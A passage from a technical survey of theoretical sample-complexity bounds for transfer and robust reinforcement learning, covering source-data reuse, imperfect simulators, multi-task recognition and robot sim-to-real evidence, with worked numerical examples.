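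Robustness can make learning harder. For sets based on the χ² divergence, which adds up squared relative changes in probability, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of order S·A·(1+σ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) on the number of samples needed. For σ around 1, their lower bound also grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴. With an effective horizon of 100, this is about 100 times as many samples as an ordinary MDP requires, ignoring constants.

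Clavier and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms*, extended the favourable result to a wider class of distances and to sets in which the opponent's choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. All these results assume a generative model. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, proved that learning can be intractable if the agent instead has to explore the nominal environment from a starting state. The opponent may send the agent to states it almost never reaches during training, so it cannot learn what to do there. They also give an efficient algorithm for cases where an additional assumption rules this out.

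These sample counts do not show how to choose σ. If σ is too small, the real environment may lie outside the set, in which case the guarantee does not apply. If σ is too large, the guaranteed value may be so low that the agent gives up most of the reward.

### Evidence from robots

Experience with real robots supports the theory's emphasis on memory. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews 232 works on transfer in robotics. In one, a four-legged robot estimates the properties of its surroundings from its recent states and adapts within a fraction of a second. In another, a humanoid robot walked outdoors without any training there, using a neural network that takes its past observations and actions as input. The four-legged robot adapts in far fewer steps than the millions in the calculation above, so the bounds are probably much too pessimistic for robots like these.

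The survey also gives examples where randomization was not enough. In a 2018 study of four-legged robots, the engineers first had to improve their model of the motors, then randomize only what remained uncertain. This fits the theory, which requires the real environment to be in the set and gives better bounds if the distribution concentrates near it. A policy for handling cloth, trained with randomized images and physics, succeeded on a real robot in about 90% of attempts at the easiest task, but only 40% at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging.

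One compromise between optimising for the average and for the worst case is to maximise the average over the worst part of the distribution, as in EPOpt, a method He and Xu describe. If the two buildings are equally likely, a robot that maximises its average over the worst 88% of cases or fewer takes the detour, while one that includes a larger share takes the corridor. He and Xu conclude that this caution helps if the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily. Caution does not guarantee success. When As and colleagues ran RAMU, an earlier robust method, with its default settings on the Unitree Go1, the robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

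It is hard to say how much each method contributes. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) describes a failure that none of these bounds would have prevented. A controller trained to swing a pendulum upright by moving a cart along a track worked in simulation. In the laboratory, it switched the motor between −10 and +10 volts so abruptly that the cart slipped and a plastic wheel broke in less than two seconds. The simulator did not include slipping or breaking wheels, so the real environment was outside the set, and the robot could not recover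 from a broken wheel.

Xu and Tran's later controller succeeded in all their experiments. For this controller, they smoothed the motor signal with a filter, randomized the parameters to which the system was most sensitive, and gradually widened the randomization ranges during training. They note that all the domain randomization bounds they know of require, at a minimum, that the number of actions be finite, whereas a motor voltage can take any value in a range.

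## Bounds on reusing data from a source environment

A robot that has to work in a new building can often practise there, but every trial takes time and may break something. Its owners may also have logs from another building or an approximate simulator. Data from these sources is easier to collect, but it differs slightly from what the robot would encounter in the new building. Researchers study how many trials in the new building this data can replace, and when using it does more harm than good.

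### More data or less bias

Lazaric's survey of 2012 mentions no finite-sample analysis of transfer, but Lazaric and Restelli (2011), in *Transfer from Multiple MDPs*, had already published one. They studied the simplest method, which puts source and target samples into one dataset and runs fitted Q-iteration on it. Each sample records a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Fitted Q-iteration gives the sample the label

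r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where Q is the current estimate of the action values. It fits a new Q to these labels by regression, computes new labels from the new Q, and repeats.

With d features, L samples in total and values of up to Vmax, the error of one round is at most of order

(error of the best linear fit) + Vmax·√(d/L) + (transfer error).

An agent that uses only its N target samples has no transfer error, but its estimation error is Vmax·√(d/N). Pooling them with source samples improves the bound if it reduces the estimation error by more than the transfer error it introduces. With d = 20 features, 200 target samples and 9,800 source samples, pooling reduces the estimation error from 0.32 to 0.04 of Vmax, so it gives the better bound if the transfer error is below about 0.27·Vmax, ignoring constants.

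More source data does not reduce the transfer error. This error is the difference between a Bellman backup in the target and one in the average MDP, whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the pooled data. Suppose 10% of a robot's recorded corridor steps come from the target building, where the failure probability is 0.01, and 90% from the source, where it is 0.001. The average failure probability is 0.0019, so the corridor appears to be worth 0.827 and the robot takes it. The robot will keep making this mistake, however much data it has, unless at least 46% of the steps come from the target.

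Sources that each match the target poorly can still match it well when averaged. A building with a failure probability of 0.019 is as far from the target as the safer source is, but an even mix of the two averages exactly 0.01, the target's failure probability. Bellman backups on this mix give the corridor its correct value of 0.366.

Lazaric and Restelli demonstrated both effects with an agent that moves left or right along a line. In the target task, the agent receives a reward of 1 in two regions. Of the four source tasks, one had a reward of −5 in these regions and one had +5, while the other two had +1 and −1 elsewhere. When the sources are mixed in equal proportions, these rewards cancel out, and the agent did not learn a good policy from 10,000 samples. An adaptive algorithm called best average transfer chose proportions of about 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%, which reproduce the target's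 rewards. After a few rounds it dropped the source with the reward of −5, because the agent's steps in that task were twice as long.

The adaptive algorithm needs additional samples from every task, including the target, to compare their Bellman backups. Lazaric and Restelli calculate that its bound is better than the bound for learning from N target samples alone only if the number of tasks is at most about d²/N^(4/3), where d is the number of features. With five tasks and 1,000 target samples, this requires at least 224 features. Adaptive transfer therefore suits complex models with little target data. In a second experiment, no mix of the sources matched the target. Transfer helped at first, but an agent that learned from target data alone soon performed better.

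### Weighting each source sample

Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the source samples but give each one a weight. For a transition from s to s′ under action a, the weight is

P_T(s′ | s, a) / P_S(s′ | s, a),

where P_T and P_S are the transition probabilities in target and source. Outcomes that are more common in the target therefore count for more.

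In the corridor, a source step that ends in failure has a weight of 0.01/0.001 = 10, and a successful step has a weight of 0.991. The weighted failure rate is 0.01 on average, as in the target. But the estimate depends on a few failures with large weights, so 10,000 source steps are only about as informative as 1,000 target steps.

Rewards have their own weights, computed in the same way. If two tasks had the same dynamics but unrelated rewards, a single combined weight would be close to zero for nearly every sample, so the agent would lose the information in the samples about the dynamics. The algorithm of Tirinzoni and colleagues first uses the reward weights to fit a model of the target's reward, then runs fitted Q-iteration with this model and the transition weights.

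Their theorem bounds the error of each round by a sum of terms for errors in the weights, the limits of the function class, the finite number of samples, and errors from earlier rounds. The finite-sample term shrinks as N^(−3/16), where N is now the number of source samples, so halving it takes about 40 times as many samples. Source data alone does not eliminate the term for errors in the weights, because the weights depend on the target's transition probabilities.

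In the corridor, this weighting is circular because computing the weight of 10 requires the target's failure probability, which the robot could use to work out the corridor's value directly. Weighting helps if the agent can estimate the weights from less target data than it would need to learn the task. Tirinzoni and colleagues estimate the weights with Gaussian processes, a regression method that assumes similar states have similar outcomes and gives an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

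The method worked well in experiments. In one, the target task was to swing up a two-link pendulum. One of the two sources had the same reward but different link lengths and masses, and the other had nearly the same dynamics but a different goal. The algorithm used almost all the reward samples from the first source and discarded those from the second. In another experiment, it learned to control a simulated water reservoir using 30 years of data from each of six others. It immediately did better than an expert's policy, whereas an earlier method that selects samples by relevance started well and then got worse.

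### Why pooled labels are biased

In ordinary regression, a learner observes every label. If source labels differ from target labels by a simple function, such as a constant, the learner can fit a model to its many source samples and estimate the difference from a few target samples. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025) explain in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* why this does not work in an MDP.

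The label of an MDP sample contains the value of the next state, which the agent has to estimate and which differs between tasks. If the agent labels source samples with the source's own values, the difference between the two Bellman backups is

Q*_T(s, a) − Q*_S(s, a) = [r_T(s, a) − r_S(s, a)]
 + γ Σ P_S(s′ | s, a) · [V*_T(s′) − V*_S(s′)]
 + γ Σ [P_T(s′ | s, a) − P_S(s′ | s, a)] · V*_T(s′).

The reward difference may be simple, and the agent can estimate it from the rewards it observes. The differences in next-state values depend on everything that may happen later, including which action is best at each later step.

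For example, suppose the target has the same transition probabilities as the source, but the detour is worth 0.95 instead of 0.6. The rewards differ only there, by 0.35. The entrance, where the robot chooses its route, is worth 0.905 in the source and 0.95 in the target, so the label for any step that leads to the entrance is 0.045 too low. This error is smaller than the reward difference, and it would be zero if the new detour were worth 0.9. In a larger environment, a simple change in the reward can lead to a complicated pattern of such errors.

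Lazaric and Restelli's algorithm partly avoids the error in the next state's value because it computes all labels from a single Q. However, it does not correct for differences in rewards or transitions, so each round adds new bias to Q, and the next round computes its labels from that biased Q.

### Re-weighted targeting

Chai, Chen and Fan change the label of a source sample to

r + γ · ω(s′ | s, a) · V_T(s′), where ω(s′ | s, a) = P_T(s′ | s, a) / P_S(s′ | s, a).

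V_T is the current estimate of the target's values. The density ratio ω is the transition weight of Tirinzoni and colleagues, but here it multiplies only the value of the next state and not the whole sample. When we average over next states in the source, P_S cancels:

r_S + γ Σ P_S · (P_T / P_S) · V_T = r_S + γ Σ P_T · V_T.

This is the target's Bellman backup with the source's reward. The only difference is r_T − r_S, which does not depend on later steps. As in regression, the agent can therefore fit a baseline to the many relabelled source samples and then learn the reward difference from its target samples.

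The target's values are unknown at the start, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step. The label there is just the reward, so the algorithm can apply an ordinary transfer method for regression. This gives an estimate of V_T for the last step, which the algorithm uses to label the samples of the step before. A better estimate at one step improves the labels at all earlier steps.

The ratio is defined only if every next state possible in the target is also possible in the source. This condition fails for the robot whose motor is 1% stronger than in its deterministic simulator, because the real next state never occurs in the simulated data.

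### Transfer Q-learning, offline and online

Chen, Jordan and Li (2022), in *Transferred Q-learning*, had earlier proved results for the case without ratios. According to Chai, Chen and Fan, their analysis assumes identical transition probabilities, so ω = 1. It also assumes that the optimal action values are linear in p features, only s of which matter, and that the coefficients of the reward difference have absolute values adding up to at most h. With n target trajectories and N source trajectories, the squared error of the estimated coefficients at each step is at most of order

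(error from the next step) + s·ln p / N + h·√(ln p / n).

Learning from the target alone replaces the last two terms with s·ln p / n. With 100 features (7 of them relevant), 50 target trajectories, 5,000 source trajectories and h = 0.2, adding the source data reduces the new error per step from about 0.64 to 0.07, ignoring constants. In this example, the advantage disappears when h reaches about 2.

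In their simulations, transfer greatly improved performance when the tasks were very similar. The target and source differed in one of seven reward coefficients, which was 1 in the target and 1.2 in the source. With 30 target trajectories, the agent chose the best action 55.5% of the time without transfer and 96.5% with 40 additional source trajectories.

For online learning, Chen, Jordan and Li use an algorithm that explores for a fixed number of episodes and then commits to a policy. Without transfer, its regret over K episodes grows as K^(2/3). Suppose there are N source trajectories and the bound h on the total reward difference is about 1/√N. The regret bound with transfer is then no larger than the bound without it once N exceeds about 2K^(2/3). For a million episodes, this requires about 20,000 source trajectories and a total reward difference of at most 0.007. This comparison somewhat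 overstates the benefit of transfer, since the best algorithms for a finite MDP have regret of order √K without any source data.

Later work allows the transition probabilities to differ. Chai, Chen and Fan use neural networks to estimate both the action values and the density ratio. Their theory does not require completeness, the condition that Bellman backups stay within the function class. They distinguish tasks where the density ratio is simpler to learn than the transition probabilities from tasks where the transitions differ so much that transferring them does not help. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead models the transition probabilities as the sum of a low-rank matrix, which a few factors can describe, and a sparse matrix, which has few non-zero entries. The regret depends mainly on how accurately the algorithm can recover the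 two matrices from data. Achieving the same regret under weaker assumptions remains an open problem.

In *Optimistic Transfer under Task Shift via Bellman Alignment*, Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply re-weighted targeting to online learning with exploration. Before each episode, their algorithm does the following for every step, from last to first.

1. It fits a baseline to the relabelled source samples.
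2. It fits a correction to the differences between the target labels and the baseline.
3. It adds an exploration bonus for uncertainty in the baseline and the correction.

Their regret bound assumes that the correction belongs to a simpler class of functions than the target's action values. With enough source data, the bound grows as

H·K^(½ + b),

where b measures the complexity of the class of corrections. Learning from scratch has the same form, with a larger b for the class of action values. (The paper's discussion prints the same exponent for both cases, but the theorem gives the smaller one for transfer.) If b falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the bound for 10,000 episodes falls from about 1,600·H to 250·H.

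A second part of the bound covers the baseline's error and shrinks slowly with the amount of source data. In one typical case, halving this part takes 16 times as many source episodes per target episode. The theorem also requires source data that cover all states and actions well, and density ratios accurate enough that their total error grows slowly. It does not count the target data needed to estimate the ratios. If the difference in transition probabilities is a simple function, the agent can set ω = 1 and let the correction account for it.

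Chai, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a four-dimensional grid with 6,561 states. It consistently obtained more reward than learning from the target alone, while naive pooling often obtained less. These experiments test the theory only loosely. Only the rewards differed between source and target, so the algorithm never had to estimate a density ratio. The reward differences were independent random numbers for each state and action, with a standard deviation three times that of the target's rewards. Such a difference is no simpler than the reward itself, so the theorem does not explain the improvement.

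### A lower bound for similar environments

The assumption about density ratios turns out to be essential. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has data from a source and can also explore the target. The two environments have the same rewards, of up to 1 per step, and their transition probabilities differ by at most ξtr in total variation distance. The agent does not know where they differ. If ξtr can be as large as 48ε/H², any algorithm needs on the order of

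H³·S·A / ε²

target samples in the worst case to come within ε of the best policy. This is the same order as for learning without source data.

The proof uses an environment with many waiting states.

1. In each waiting state, the agent stays where it is with probability 1 − 1/H. Otherwise it moves to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives nothing. It can never leave either of them.
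2. In the source, the good and bad states are equally likely whatever the agent does.
3. In the target, each waiting state has one special action that raises the chance of the good state from ½ to ½ + η when the agent leaves, with η = 48ε/H.

All actions are equivalent in the source, so even unlimited source data contain no information about which actions are special in the target. To detect a bias of η, the agent must leave a waiting state about 1/η² times with a given action, and each departure takes about H steps. Testing all S·A state-action pairs therefore takes about S·A·H/η² steps, which is of order H³·S·A/ε².

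With 1,000 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 100 and an ε of about 0.02, the theorem requires at least 125 million target samples. The transition probabilities differ by at most 0.0001.

This is consistent with the simulation lemma. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the lemma limits the loss of the source's best policy to about 2H²·ξtr. In the example, this bound is 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the actual loss is below 0.4. The agent therefore gets a good policy from the source without any target samples. It needs the 125 million samples to reduce the loss further, to 0.02.

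In general, if ξtr is at most ε/(2H²), the source policy is already within ε of the best and the agent needs no target data. The lower bound applies once ξtr reaches 48ε/H², about 100 times that threshold. Similarity thus provides a good starting point, but in the worst case it does not reduce the target data needed for the remaining improvement.

### Learning with an imperfect simulator

A simulator that is correct almost everywhere can be equally unhelpful. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2018), Jiang proved that if a simulator is wrong about one action in one state, and the agent does not know which, the agent may still need a number of real trials that grows with the number of states.

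For example, suppose a robot has 1,000 doors to choose from. In the simulator, they all lead to empty rooms, but in the real building one of them leads to a reward. The simulator is accurate for the other 999 doors but doesn't help the robot find the one with the reward, so the robot has to try about 500 doors on average.

The problem would be easier if the simulator made the opposite mistake and showed a reward behind a door that really leads to an empty room. The robot would go there, notice the error, correct its model and plan again. Each trial removes an error, so the number of trials depends on the number of errors, not the number of states. Jiang gives conditions that exclude the difficult cases, and algorithms for which the number of real trials does not depend on the number of states.

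Feng, Yin and Yang reached a similar negative result in *Does Knowledge Transfer Always Help to Learn a Better Policy?* (2019). Even if the agent knows an approximate model completely and has a generative model of the real environment, it may need as many samples as without the approximate model. A later version of their paper adds a positive result. An approximate model can rule out actions that are clearly bad, and the number of samples is then of order

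N / ((1−γ)³ε²),

where N is the number of state–action pairs that are near-optimal in the model. This replaces the S·A in the usual bound.

Lecarpentier and colleagues' algorithm, LRMax, rules out actions in a similar way. If both routes take 100 steps and the simulator matches the safer building, LRMax can rule out the detour when the possible difference is 0.001 per step, but not when it is 0.009. In Qu and colleagues' construction, all actions are equally good in the source, so N equals S·A and the model saves nothing.

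### Changes that are either large or absent

The lower bound depends on differences that are too small to detect without many samples. Qu and colleagues therefore study β-separable shifts, in which the source and target transition probabilities for each state and action are either identical or at least β apart in total variation distance. A blocked doorway is such a shift, but slightly more slippery floors throughout a building qualify only if β is small.

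Their algorithm, HySRL, first finds out where the environments differ.

1. It explores the target without regard to reward until its estimate of every next-state distribution is within β/4 of the truth. The source data must be equally accurate.
2. It marks a state–action pair as shifted if the two estimates are more than β/2 apart. If the true distributions are identical, the estimates cannot be that far apart. If the true distributions are at least β apart, the estimates are at least β/2 apart.
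3. It then learns a policy by optimistic exploration. It uses only target data for the shifted pairs and only source data for all the others.

The agent must also be able to reach every state–action pair with a probability of at least σ at some step. Let |B| be the number of shifted pairs. With high probability, HySRL finds an ε-optimal policy with a number of target samples of order

min{ H³·S·A/ε², H³·|B|/ε² + H²·S²·A/(σβ)² },

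ignoring logarithms. If the second expression is the larger one, the algorithm ignores the source and learns from scratch.

The number of samples needed to find the shifted pairs, H²·S²·A/(σβ)², does not depend on ε, so it matters less as the required accuracy rises. For example, consider an environment with 1,000 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 100, in which 40 of the 4,000 state–action pairs have shifted. Let β = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows.

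| Required accuracy ε (values from 0 to 100) | Learning from scratch | Finding the shift and using source data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 0.01 | 40 trillion | 16.4 trillion |
| 0.001 | 4,000 trillion | 56 trillion |

Although only 1% of the pairs have shifted, the source data help only if ε is below about 0.016. This is partly because the algorithm has to check every pair, even those that no good policy would visit. Source data would save nothing on the corridor itself, because the failure probability has changed at every step.

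HySRL can also combine several sources, and then has to relearn only the state-action pairs for which every source is wrong. A source that is wrong in many places can still be useful if it is right where the others are wrong. In the average MDP of Lazaric and Restelli, by contrast, the errors of different sources have to cancel.

Qu and colleagues tested HySRL in a grid world with 16 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20. In both the source and target environments, the agent sometimes moved in the wrong direction, and the target also had three states that the agent could not leave. HySRL learned the best policy with about a million target samples, while BPI-UCBVI, a leading algorithm that uses only target data, converged more slowly. The source dataset came from 100,000 episodes, or two million steps, so HySRL reduced the number of target samples but not the total number of samples.

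### When negative transfer can be excluded

If the assumptions hold, HySRL's bound is never of higher order than that of learning from scratch. The assumption about β is the hardest to check. If β is set too high, the agent may miss a small shift at a state-action pair, keep using the source data there, and never correct the error, however long it explores. When Qu and colleagues set β to 0.45 and varied the true shift from 0.05 to 0.4, the policy became only slightly worse and still beat BPI-UCBVI for the same number of samples. However, the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee for an undetected shift of 0.05 at a horizon of 20, so the same mistake could do much more harm in another environment.

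LRMax has a similar guarantee, provided its upper limits on action values are valid. The other methods have weaker guarantees or none. Lazaric and Restelli's adaptive algorithm has a bound that may be better or worse than the bound for learning without source data. They also describe a version that uses less source data as target data accumulate, which avoided negative transfer in their experiments, but they proved no guarantee for it. Importance weighting and re-weighted targeting can both do harm if the estimated ratios are wrong, and the agent needs target data to check them.

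Without assuming anything about the source, an agent can limit the harm from misleading source data by learning one policy with that data and another without it, then testing both in the target. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 876 test episodes per policy are enough to measure both values to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The policy with the higher score is then at most 0.1 worse than the other. This limits the harm to the final policy but not the reward lost during learning, and the tests can take more target episodes than the source data saved.

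## Bounds on learning faster after earlier tasks

A robot that has worked in many buildings may have learned that every building is one of a few types, or it may have learned which features of its camera images matter. Either could help it learn faster in a new building. Theorists have bounded the possible speedup, first for a finite list of known environments and later for features that many environments share.

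### Recognising one of a few known tasks

Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that faces a long series of tasks. Each task is drawn at random from M environments with the same states and actions, and the agent isn't told which one it faces. One of their examples is a tutoring system whose students fall into a few types. Their algorithm has two phases.

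1. In the first tasks, the agent learns from scratch with E³, the exploration algorithm of Kearns and Singh, and stores everything it observes.
2. It groups the tasks whose estimated rewards and transition probabilities are close in every state, and pools the data within each group. Each group gives one model.
3. In each later task, all the models start as candidates. The agent compares how well they predict each reward and next state, and drops a candidate once its accumulated squared error is clearly larger than a rival's.
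4. When one candidate remains, the agent adds that group's data to its own. This often completes its knowledge of the environment at once.

If the rarest of M task types has probability p, about ln(M/δ)/p tasks in the first phase are enough to include every type with probability 1 − δ. For three equally likely types and 95% confidence, that is 13 tasks.

The main theorem concerns the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε below optimal. That number is proportional to how often the agent visits state–action pairs it does not yet know well enough. In each later task these visits are at most of order

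N·Vmax²·M / (ε²(1−γ)²) + D·M²/Γ²,

where N is the largest number of possible next states, Vmax the highest possible value and D the diameter. Any two environments differ by more than Γ at some state and action. Without transfer, the first term would contain S·A in place of M. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 types, it is therefore 400 times smaller. The second term is the cost of recognising the task. Each pair of candidates may have its own revealing state, which takes about D steps to reach, and the agent needs about 1/Γ² observations there.

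The theorem also requires every task to last at least about D·S·A/Γ² steps, so that the agent can visit every state-action pair and assign the task to the right group. With D = 20 and Γ = 0.1, this is about 8 million steps. The guarantee of fewer mistakes therefore does not cover shorter tasks.

To guard against negative transfer, the algorithm also counts a state–action pair as known after enough visits in the current task alone, so the bound is never worse than that of E³, up to logarithmic factors. In a test with three small grid worlds that differed only in their rewards, the agent did much better in later tasks than in its first ones. Over 150 tasks, it also earned more reward than an earlier Bayesian method, which started well but hardly improved.

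### Asking the most informative question

An agent can recognise its task sooner if it deliberately looks for evidence. *Sequential Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Tirinzoni, Poiani and Restelli, 2020) studies an agent that has approximate models of the possible tasks and can sample any state and action in the new one. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. It discards every model that does not fit the samples so far.
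2. It checks whether the best policy of some remaining model is near-optimal in all the remaining models. If so, it stops and uses that policy.
3. Otherwise, it samples the state and action that best separate two of the remaining models.

Because of the second step, the agent does not need to identify its task completely. A robot choosing between the corridor and the detour only has to find out whether the corridor's failure probability is below 0.0051. It does not need to distinguish 0.001 from 0.003.

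The number of samples is at most of order

min{S·A, M} / (max{Γ², ε²}·(1−γ)⁴),

ignoring logarithms, where Γ now measures the smallest gap between the new task and any other model. Once ε is smaller than Γ, asking for more accuracy costs nothing extra, because the agent already has a good policy for each model and only has to choose. This form of the bound is pessimistic. The full theorem depends on the most informative state and action, whereas the bound of Brunskill and Li depends on the smallest difference that still separates two tasks.

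However, the algorithm uses the stored models only if their largest error is below ε(1−γ)/(4(1+γ)), and otherwise learns from scratch. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the limit is about 0.0013. The models' errors shrink as a constant divided by the square root of the number of earlier tasks, so with a constant of 1 the agent would need over 600,000 earlier tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues call this requirement quite conservative in practice, though unavoidable in the worst case.

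They also drop the assumption that tasks arrive independently. A self-driving car, for example, tends to face heavy traffic in the early morning and moderate traffic later. The agent can model the sequence of tasks as a hidden Markov model, estimate how likely each task is to follow another, and rule out improbable tasks before taking any samples.

In one experiment, the agent had to find a door between two rooms and then a goal, with 12 known combinations of door and goal. Methods that identified the task found the best policy within very few episodes. MaxQInit, which starts from optimistic values based on earlier tasks, took longer because those values led the agent towards the wall.

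### How many trips identify the building

In the running example, suppose the robot knows it is in either the safer or the more dangerous building, and a technician returns it to the start after each trip. An arrival through the corridor is 0.905/0.366 = 2.5 times as likely in the safer building, and a failure is 0.634/0.095 = 6.7 times as likely in the more dangerous one. The robot can multiply these ratios across trips and stop testing when the odds reach 1,000 to 1.

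In the dangerous building, the test takes about 9 trips on average, and each trip adds 0.234 to the regret. Including the small chance of a wrong conclusion, the regret over 1,000 trips is a little over 2, compared with about 7 for the earlier rule of always making 20 trial trips. In the safer building, the test takes about 12 trips and adds no regret, because the corridor is the right route there.

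For K trips, the robot should wait until the odds reach about K to 1, since a mistake could add to its regret on every remaining trip. Its regret in the dangerous building then grows as roughly 0.27·ln K, which is 1.9 for a thousand trips and 3.7 for a million, not counting the small additions above.

The robot might also know how common each type of building is. If 99% of buildings are dangerous, it starts with odds of 99 to 1 and needs only a further factor of K/99. This prior knowledge provides a fixed amount of evidence, while the amount required grows with the number of trips. On a logarithmic scale, it provides two thirds of the evidence needed for a thousand trips, but only a sixth of that needed for a trillion.

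### What knowing the distribution is worth

Ye and colleagues proved a general theorem based on the same intuition. They construct a set of environments and an algorithm that is given only the number of episodes, K. A second algorithm is also given the exact distribution D from which the target environment is drawn. For every D with a positive, continuous density over the set, the second algorithm's regret is at least 1/16 of the first's as K goes to infinity. Even perfect pre-training on D therefore reduces regret by at most a constant factor in the long run. They conjecture that the constant could be arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean no improvement.

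Pre-training can help a great deal when the number of episodes is fixed. The algorithm PCE (policy collection-elimination) prepares a short list of policies during pre-training, then tries them in turn in the target environment.

1. It draws N training environments, finds a near-optimal policy for each, and measures the value of every policy in every environment.
2. A policy from environment j covers environment i if it is near-optimal there and earns nearly the same value as in j. PCE looks for a small set of policies that covers nearly all the training environments.
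3. If the set is too large for N environments to give a reliable estimate, PCE doubles N and starts again.
4. In the target, it runs the policy with the highest recorded value. If the average reward strays too far from that value, it strikes the policy off and moves to the next.

With total reward of at most 1 per episode, the expected regret is of order

√(C(D)·K),

up to logarithms and a smaller term. C(D) is the size of the smallest set of environments that together have probability at least 1 − 1/√K. If all M environments are equally likely, C(D) is close to M. If each environment is half as likely as the one before, C(D) is only about 10 for a million episodes, even if the list is infinite.

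The usual regret without pre-training is of order √(S·A·H·K). With 1,000 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 100 and a million episodes, that is about 632,000, compared with about 3,200 after pre-training when C(D) = 10. But pre-training with PCE requires on the order of C(D)·K training environments, here 10 million, and each policy has to be tested in each of them.

For the two buildings, the list would contain the corridor with a value of 0.905 and the detour with a value of 0.6. In a run of 1,000 trips in the dangerous building, PCE's rule rejects the corridor after about 140 trips, for a regret of about 32. Weighing the evidence directly gives a regret of 2. PCE's regret is higher because its rule does not use the corridor's known value in the dangerous building.

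No algorithm can improve much on √(C(D)·K) in general. Ye and colleagues prove that for any method of pre-training and fine-tuning, there is a distribution on which the regret is at least of order min{√(C(D)·K), K}, however many training environments the method uses. A standard example has M levers, one of which gives about √(M/K) more reward than the others. Detecting a difference this small takes about K/M pulls of each lever, which uses up all K episodes, so the agent's regret is about √(M/K)·K = √(M·K).

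### Why the theorems agree

The constant-factor theorem and the PCE bound cover different cases. The theorem assumes a continuous density, which gives any finite set of environments zero probability, so C(D) is infinite and the PCE bound guarantees nothing. If D favours a few environments, C(D) can be small for a given K, but it may rise with K. In the halving example, it rises from 10 to 20 when K goes from a million to a trillion.

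The uninformed algorithm in the first theorem does not know the probabilities, but its design may depend on the set of possible environments. So the theorem does not rule out a large benefit from learning which environments are possible. PCE's advantage over learning from scratch comes mainly from this knowledge.

C(D) can also overstate the difficulty because it counts environments rather than policies. Suppose there are thousands of buildings, with failure probabilities spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.01. C(D) is then in the thousands or close to the number of episodes. But for 1,000 trips, about six entries would cover all the buildings, with five for the corridor at different values and one for the detour. Ye and colleagues suggest that additional assumptions might allow a bound based on the number of policies.

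The logarithmic regret in the corridor does not contradict their lower bound either, because the levers become harder to tell apart as K grows, whereas the two buildings always differ by the same amount.

### When recognition is fast

*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) studies what perfect pre-training could achieve when the tasks are clearly different. The agent knows all M environments exactly and has to find out which one it is in. Mutti and Tamar measure regret in the worst of the M environments, while Ye and colleagues average it over them.

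Like Chen and colleagues in their analysis of domain randomization, they assume that every two environments differ by at least λ at some state and action. The agent must also be able to reach this state within an episode. Adapting that analysis, they obtain a regret of order

H·M²·log(MK) / λ⁴,

apart from further logarithms. The agent holds a series of duels between two candidates, and each duel eliminates one, so there are M − 1 duels. In each duel it must reach a revealing state, but the best route there may depend on the environment. It therefore tries the route for every remaining candidate in turn, which gives the second factor of M.

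Mutti and Tamar prove a lower bound on regret of order H·M·log(K)/λ, so at least one factor of M is unavoidable. The bound holds for numbers of episodes up to some finite limit. In the hard example, one chain of states contains the best option and others that are only slightly worse. A second chain shows which environment the agent is in but gives a lower reward. An agent that never takes the second chain cannot identify the best option and has a regret of order √K.

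Regret proportional to M is still too high if there are millions of possible tasks. Mutti and Tamar describe three kinds of structure that reduce this regret.

| Structure of the M tasks | Replaces M² by | Example with about 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that the agent can tell apart: G clusters of at most N tasks | G² + N² | 2,225 for 25 clusters of 40 |
| A single test always splits the remaining tasks roughly in half | about log₂M | 10 |
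| I policies reach the revealing states in every task | I | 5 if five such policies exist |

A film recommender could first learn which genre a user likes and then which films. A robot exploring in the dark could switch on a torch, which is a revealing policy because it helps on any terrain.

As in the bound of Chen and colleagues, the factor 1/λ⁴ is far too large for the two buildings, because λ measures the difference in a single step. The outcomes of a whole trip differ by 1.08 in L1 distance, so treating the trip as one action would reduce the factor from millions to less than 1. Mutti and Tamar suggest studying separation between whole trajectories in future work, and they leave open what happens if the agent knows the tasks only approximately.

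### Linear and low-rank MDPs

Tasks may also share something more general than membership of a short list. In a linear MDP, the agent knows d features φ(s, a) of each state and action, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in them:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′),  r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ.

A low-rank MDP has the same transition probabilities, but the agent does not know φ. For example, φ might encode a robot's position in a building, which the robot has to work out from camera images.

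The linear MDP assumption is much stronger than assuming that optimal values are linear in the features φ, which still allows exponential lower bounds. In a linear MDP, the Bellman backup of any function is linear in φ. The completeness condition of Wang, Foster and Kakade therefore holds, and the agent can learn values by ordinary regression. Its regret depends on the feature dimension d, not on the number of states. If many tasks share φ and differ only in μ and θ, the agent can learn φ from the source tasks and fit only the simpler parts in the target task.

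Lu, Huang and Du (2021), in *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP*, bound the saving for an agent with a generative model of every task. With T source tasks, N samples from each and n samples from the target, the loss is at most of order

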